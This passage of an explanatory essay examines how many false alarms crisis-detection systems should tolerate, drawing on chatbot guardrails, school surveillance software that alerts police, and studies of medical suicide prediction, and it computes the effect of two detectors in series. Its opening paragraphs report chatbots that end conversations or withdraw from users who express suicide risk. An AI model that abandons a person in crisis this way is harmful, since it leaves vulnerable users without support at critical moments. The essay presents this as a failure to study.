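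A correct flag can also harm the user. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, a review of 27 studies, cites one in which safety guardrails harmed users by ending therapeutic conversations at critical moments. Another review, *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, describes an app called Clare R that directs users to crisis services and blocks further use when it detects a safety concern. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), the tested model tended to withdraw from users who expressed risk factors for suicide over the course of a conversation.

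If cutting off the conversation leaves a suicidal person worse off, even a correct flag does harm, and no threshold makes cutting it off worthwhile. The Zurich researchers instead propose an "emergency mode", in which a cautious detector runs separately and the chatbot keeps supporting the user under tighter safety limits. False alarms would then do little enough harm to justify using a very sensitive prompt.

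### School monitoring software

Schools have used automated flagging for longer than chatbot companies have, and with more drastic responses. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) analysed the websites of 14 companies that monitor students' online activity. Ten said they use AI to flag activity, but only six said they have a team that reviews the flags. Twelve said they monitor students around the clock, including outside school. Two have their own staff respond to crises, and those staff can contact the police at their discretion.

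A system that can send the police to a child's home at night needs a high threshold for raising an alert. *Your Kids Are Being Watched* (Jackson, 2026) reports that alerts from the monitoring company GoGuardian reached school police in Baltimore on nights and weekends. It also cites a finding by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that GoGuardian's false alarms outnumber its accurate ones. In one example, the software flagged Bible verses because they contained the word "naked". That example is about sexual content, so the finding doesn't show how often alerts about suicide are wrong.

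More false alarms than accurate ones would be an excellent result if each alarm only displayed a banner, but a poor one if each alarm sent police, even if a visit helped a suicidal student twice as much as it harmed any other student. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) describes such an error in weapon detection, where a school's AI system mistook a bag of chips for a weapon and police came.

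Telling an adult can also do harm unrelated to suicide. Jackson writes that some LGBTQ students reported that monitoring software had outed them. He also cites a 2023 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that found scant evidence that these tools prevent youth suicide. O'Daffer and Bloss also found little research on whether they work. Without an estimate of the benefit, a school can't say how many false alarms it should accept. Because the response is so intrusive, the company should have to provide that estimate.

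### The dispute over suicide prediction in medicine

Psychiatrists have argued for years about how much a low predictive value matters in software that searches health records for patients who may attempt suicide. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 64 such models from 17 studies with more than 14 million participants. Most did well on overall measures of accuracy, but in most of them no more than 1% of the patients flagged as at risk of dying by suicide did so. The review concludes that the models' accuracy in predicting a future event is "near 0".

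Newer methods give similar results. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records. In studies that followed a group of patients over time, the algorithms caught 45% of suicides with a specificity of 95%, and about 6% of their flags for suicide were correct. For self-harm, they caught 46% of cases in studies of this kind but 82% in studies that recruited cases and controls separately, as the spectrum effect would predict.

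The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common suicide is in the population. Spittal and colleagues calculate that if an algorithm had a likelihood ratio of 10, slightly better than the pooled results, 0.1% of its flags for suicide would be correct in the general population, compared with 17% among people who had left hospital after treatment for self-harm. They judge the algorithms too inaccurate both for screening and for deciding who gets treatment.

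Defenders of the models accept most of these numbers but reject the conclusion. Ross and colleagues asked how accurate a model must be to be cost-effective in US primary care, which they defined as costing no more than $150,000 for each extra year of life in full health. They compared follow-up phone calls, which cost $96 per patient, with therapy, which cost $1,088.

| Share of flagged patients who go on to | attempt suicide | die by suicide |
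|---|---|---|
| Needed to justify follow-up calls | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| Needed to justify therapy | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Achieved by existing models | 2% to 6% | 0.1% to 0.3% |

At the 0.8% threshold, 992 of every 1,000 flagged patients would not have attempted suicide. Calling all 1,000 would prevent between one and two attempts. Ross and colleagues think making that many calls is reasonable because an attempt does so much damage, and they point out that doctors accept similar odds elsewhere. US guidelines recommend offering anticoagulants to patients with an irregular heartbeat once their yearly risk of a stroke exceeds 0.6% to 2%.

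Their results also fit the cost rule. Halving or doubling the suicide risk in the population left the predictive value needed for calls at about 0.8%, but the sensitivity needed to reach it was 34% when the risk was halved and 8% when it was doubled. Halving the benefit of the calls doubled the required predictive value to 1.6%.

Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) argue in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* that the right threshold depends on the intervention, and that a low predictive value may not be a problem if being flagged does no harm. Fixed targets don't account for this. In *The 'double whammy' of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, Fanshawe and Fazel (2021) cite a review that judged 35 suicide prediction studies partly against targets of 80% sensitivity and 50% specificity. A test that barely met those targets would have a likelihood ratio of 1.6, far worse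 than the 6.5 to 9.9 that Spittal and colleagues found.

Critics of the models have two good answers. The first is that the gains are modest. In Ross and colleagues' simulation, a model with 25% sensitivity and 95% specificity would lower the suicide rate by about 3% if it led to calls and 10% if it led to therapy. The second is that when sensitivity is below 50%, more than half of the people who go on to harm themselves don't get an intervention that could have helped them. Spittal and colleagues, who make this second point, would rather offer every patient treated for self-harm a proper assessment and aftercare.

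Part of the disagreement comes from not specifying which patients are meant. About 16% of people treated in hospital for self-harm harm themselves again within a year. That is so far above the 0.8% needed to justify calls that everyone in this group should get one, and using an algorithm to exclude some of them can only do harm. In primary care, where about 0.17% of patients attempt suicide in a year, calling everyone would cost too much, so an algorithm can help choose whom to call.

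The defenders are right that a predictive value of 1% doesn't make a model useless, but they haven't shown that using one helps. Ross and colleagues had no evidence on how well calls or therapy work for outpatients flagged by a model, and recommended pilot studies. Three years later, Seyedsalehi and Fazel knew of no study that had tested how any suicide prediction model affects patients.

The two sides agree more about coercion. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, a study of models based on health records, says that low predictive value and the potential for harm rule out relying on these models for steps such as involuntary psychiatric holds. It is more favourable to low-risk uses, such as prompting a clinician to ask further questions.

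These thresholds don't transfer directly to chatbots, because a crisis detector looks for what a person is expressing now, and most people who express suicidal thoughts will not attempt suicide. Suppose 4% of correctly flagged users would attempt suicide within a year, and wrongly flagged users have the ordinary risk of about 0.17%. If 5.8% of flags are correct, as projected for the Verily filter at 0.05% prevalence, about 0.4% of all flagged users would make an attempt. That is half the rate Ross and colleagues require for follow-up calls. An operator that wanted to offer calls would first have to remove many of the false alarms.

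### Two detectors in a row

A second detector can do this by checking only what the first one flags, as in the systems built by Ash's maker and Sword Health. Suppose the first has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 95%, and the second 95% and 98%. If their errors are independent, the combined rates are:

sensitivity = 0.99 × 0.95 = 94%

false positive rate = 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1%

| Per million messages, 500 of them crises | After the first detector | After both |
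|---|---|---|
| Crises caught | 495 | 470 |
| Crises missed | 5 | 30 |
| False alarms | 49,975 | 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 1.0% | 32% |

The second detector removes 98% of the false alarms but catches 25 fewer crises. It also changes which responses make sense. Its flags are correct 32% of the time, so under the same assumptions about suicide attempts as before, about 1.4% of flagged users would make an attempt. That is enough to justify a phone call. Under the invented ratios, the operator could also message a parent but should still not send the police.

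The operator could still respond to those 25 crises with a banner. It could show one to everyone the first detector flags, since a 1% chance of a crisis is enough to justify a banner, and reserve the calls for people both detectors flag.

These figures assume that the two detectors make errors independently. The second detector's 98% specificity was measured on harmless messages in general, but the only harmless messages it will see are those that fooled the first. These are things like crime novels, song lyrics and jokes about dying of embarrassment, and they may well fool it too. If it wrongly confirmed 20% of them instead of 2%, there would be about 10,000 false alarms and only 4.5% of flags would be correct. By the same calculations, the phone call and the message to a parent would no longer be justified.

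Correlated errors have almost no effect on sensitivity. The system catches a crisis only if both detectors do, so its sensitivity can't exceed 95%, the lower of their two sensitivities. It also can't fall below 94%, because the detectors miss 1% and 5% of crises, or at most 6% between them. But the false positive rate could be anywhere from zero to 2%. At 2%, there would be 20,000 false alarms, and about 2.3% of flags would be correct.

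| Harmless messages the second detector wrongly confirms | False alarms per million | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of those the first flagged (independent errors) | 1,000 | 32% |
| 20% | 9,995 | 4.5% |
| 40% (the most its 98% specificity allows) | 19,990 | 2.3% |

Multiplying the two published specificities is therefore a poor way to predict how many false alarms will remain. The operator can instead run the first detector on its own traffic, have clinicians label a random sample of the messages it flags, and test the second detector on that sample. A sample of 1,000 messages would include about 990 harmless ones, enough to distinguish an error rate of 2% from one of 20%. It would include only about ten crises, too few to measure how many the second detector misses.
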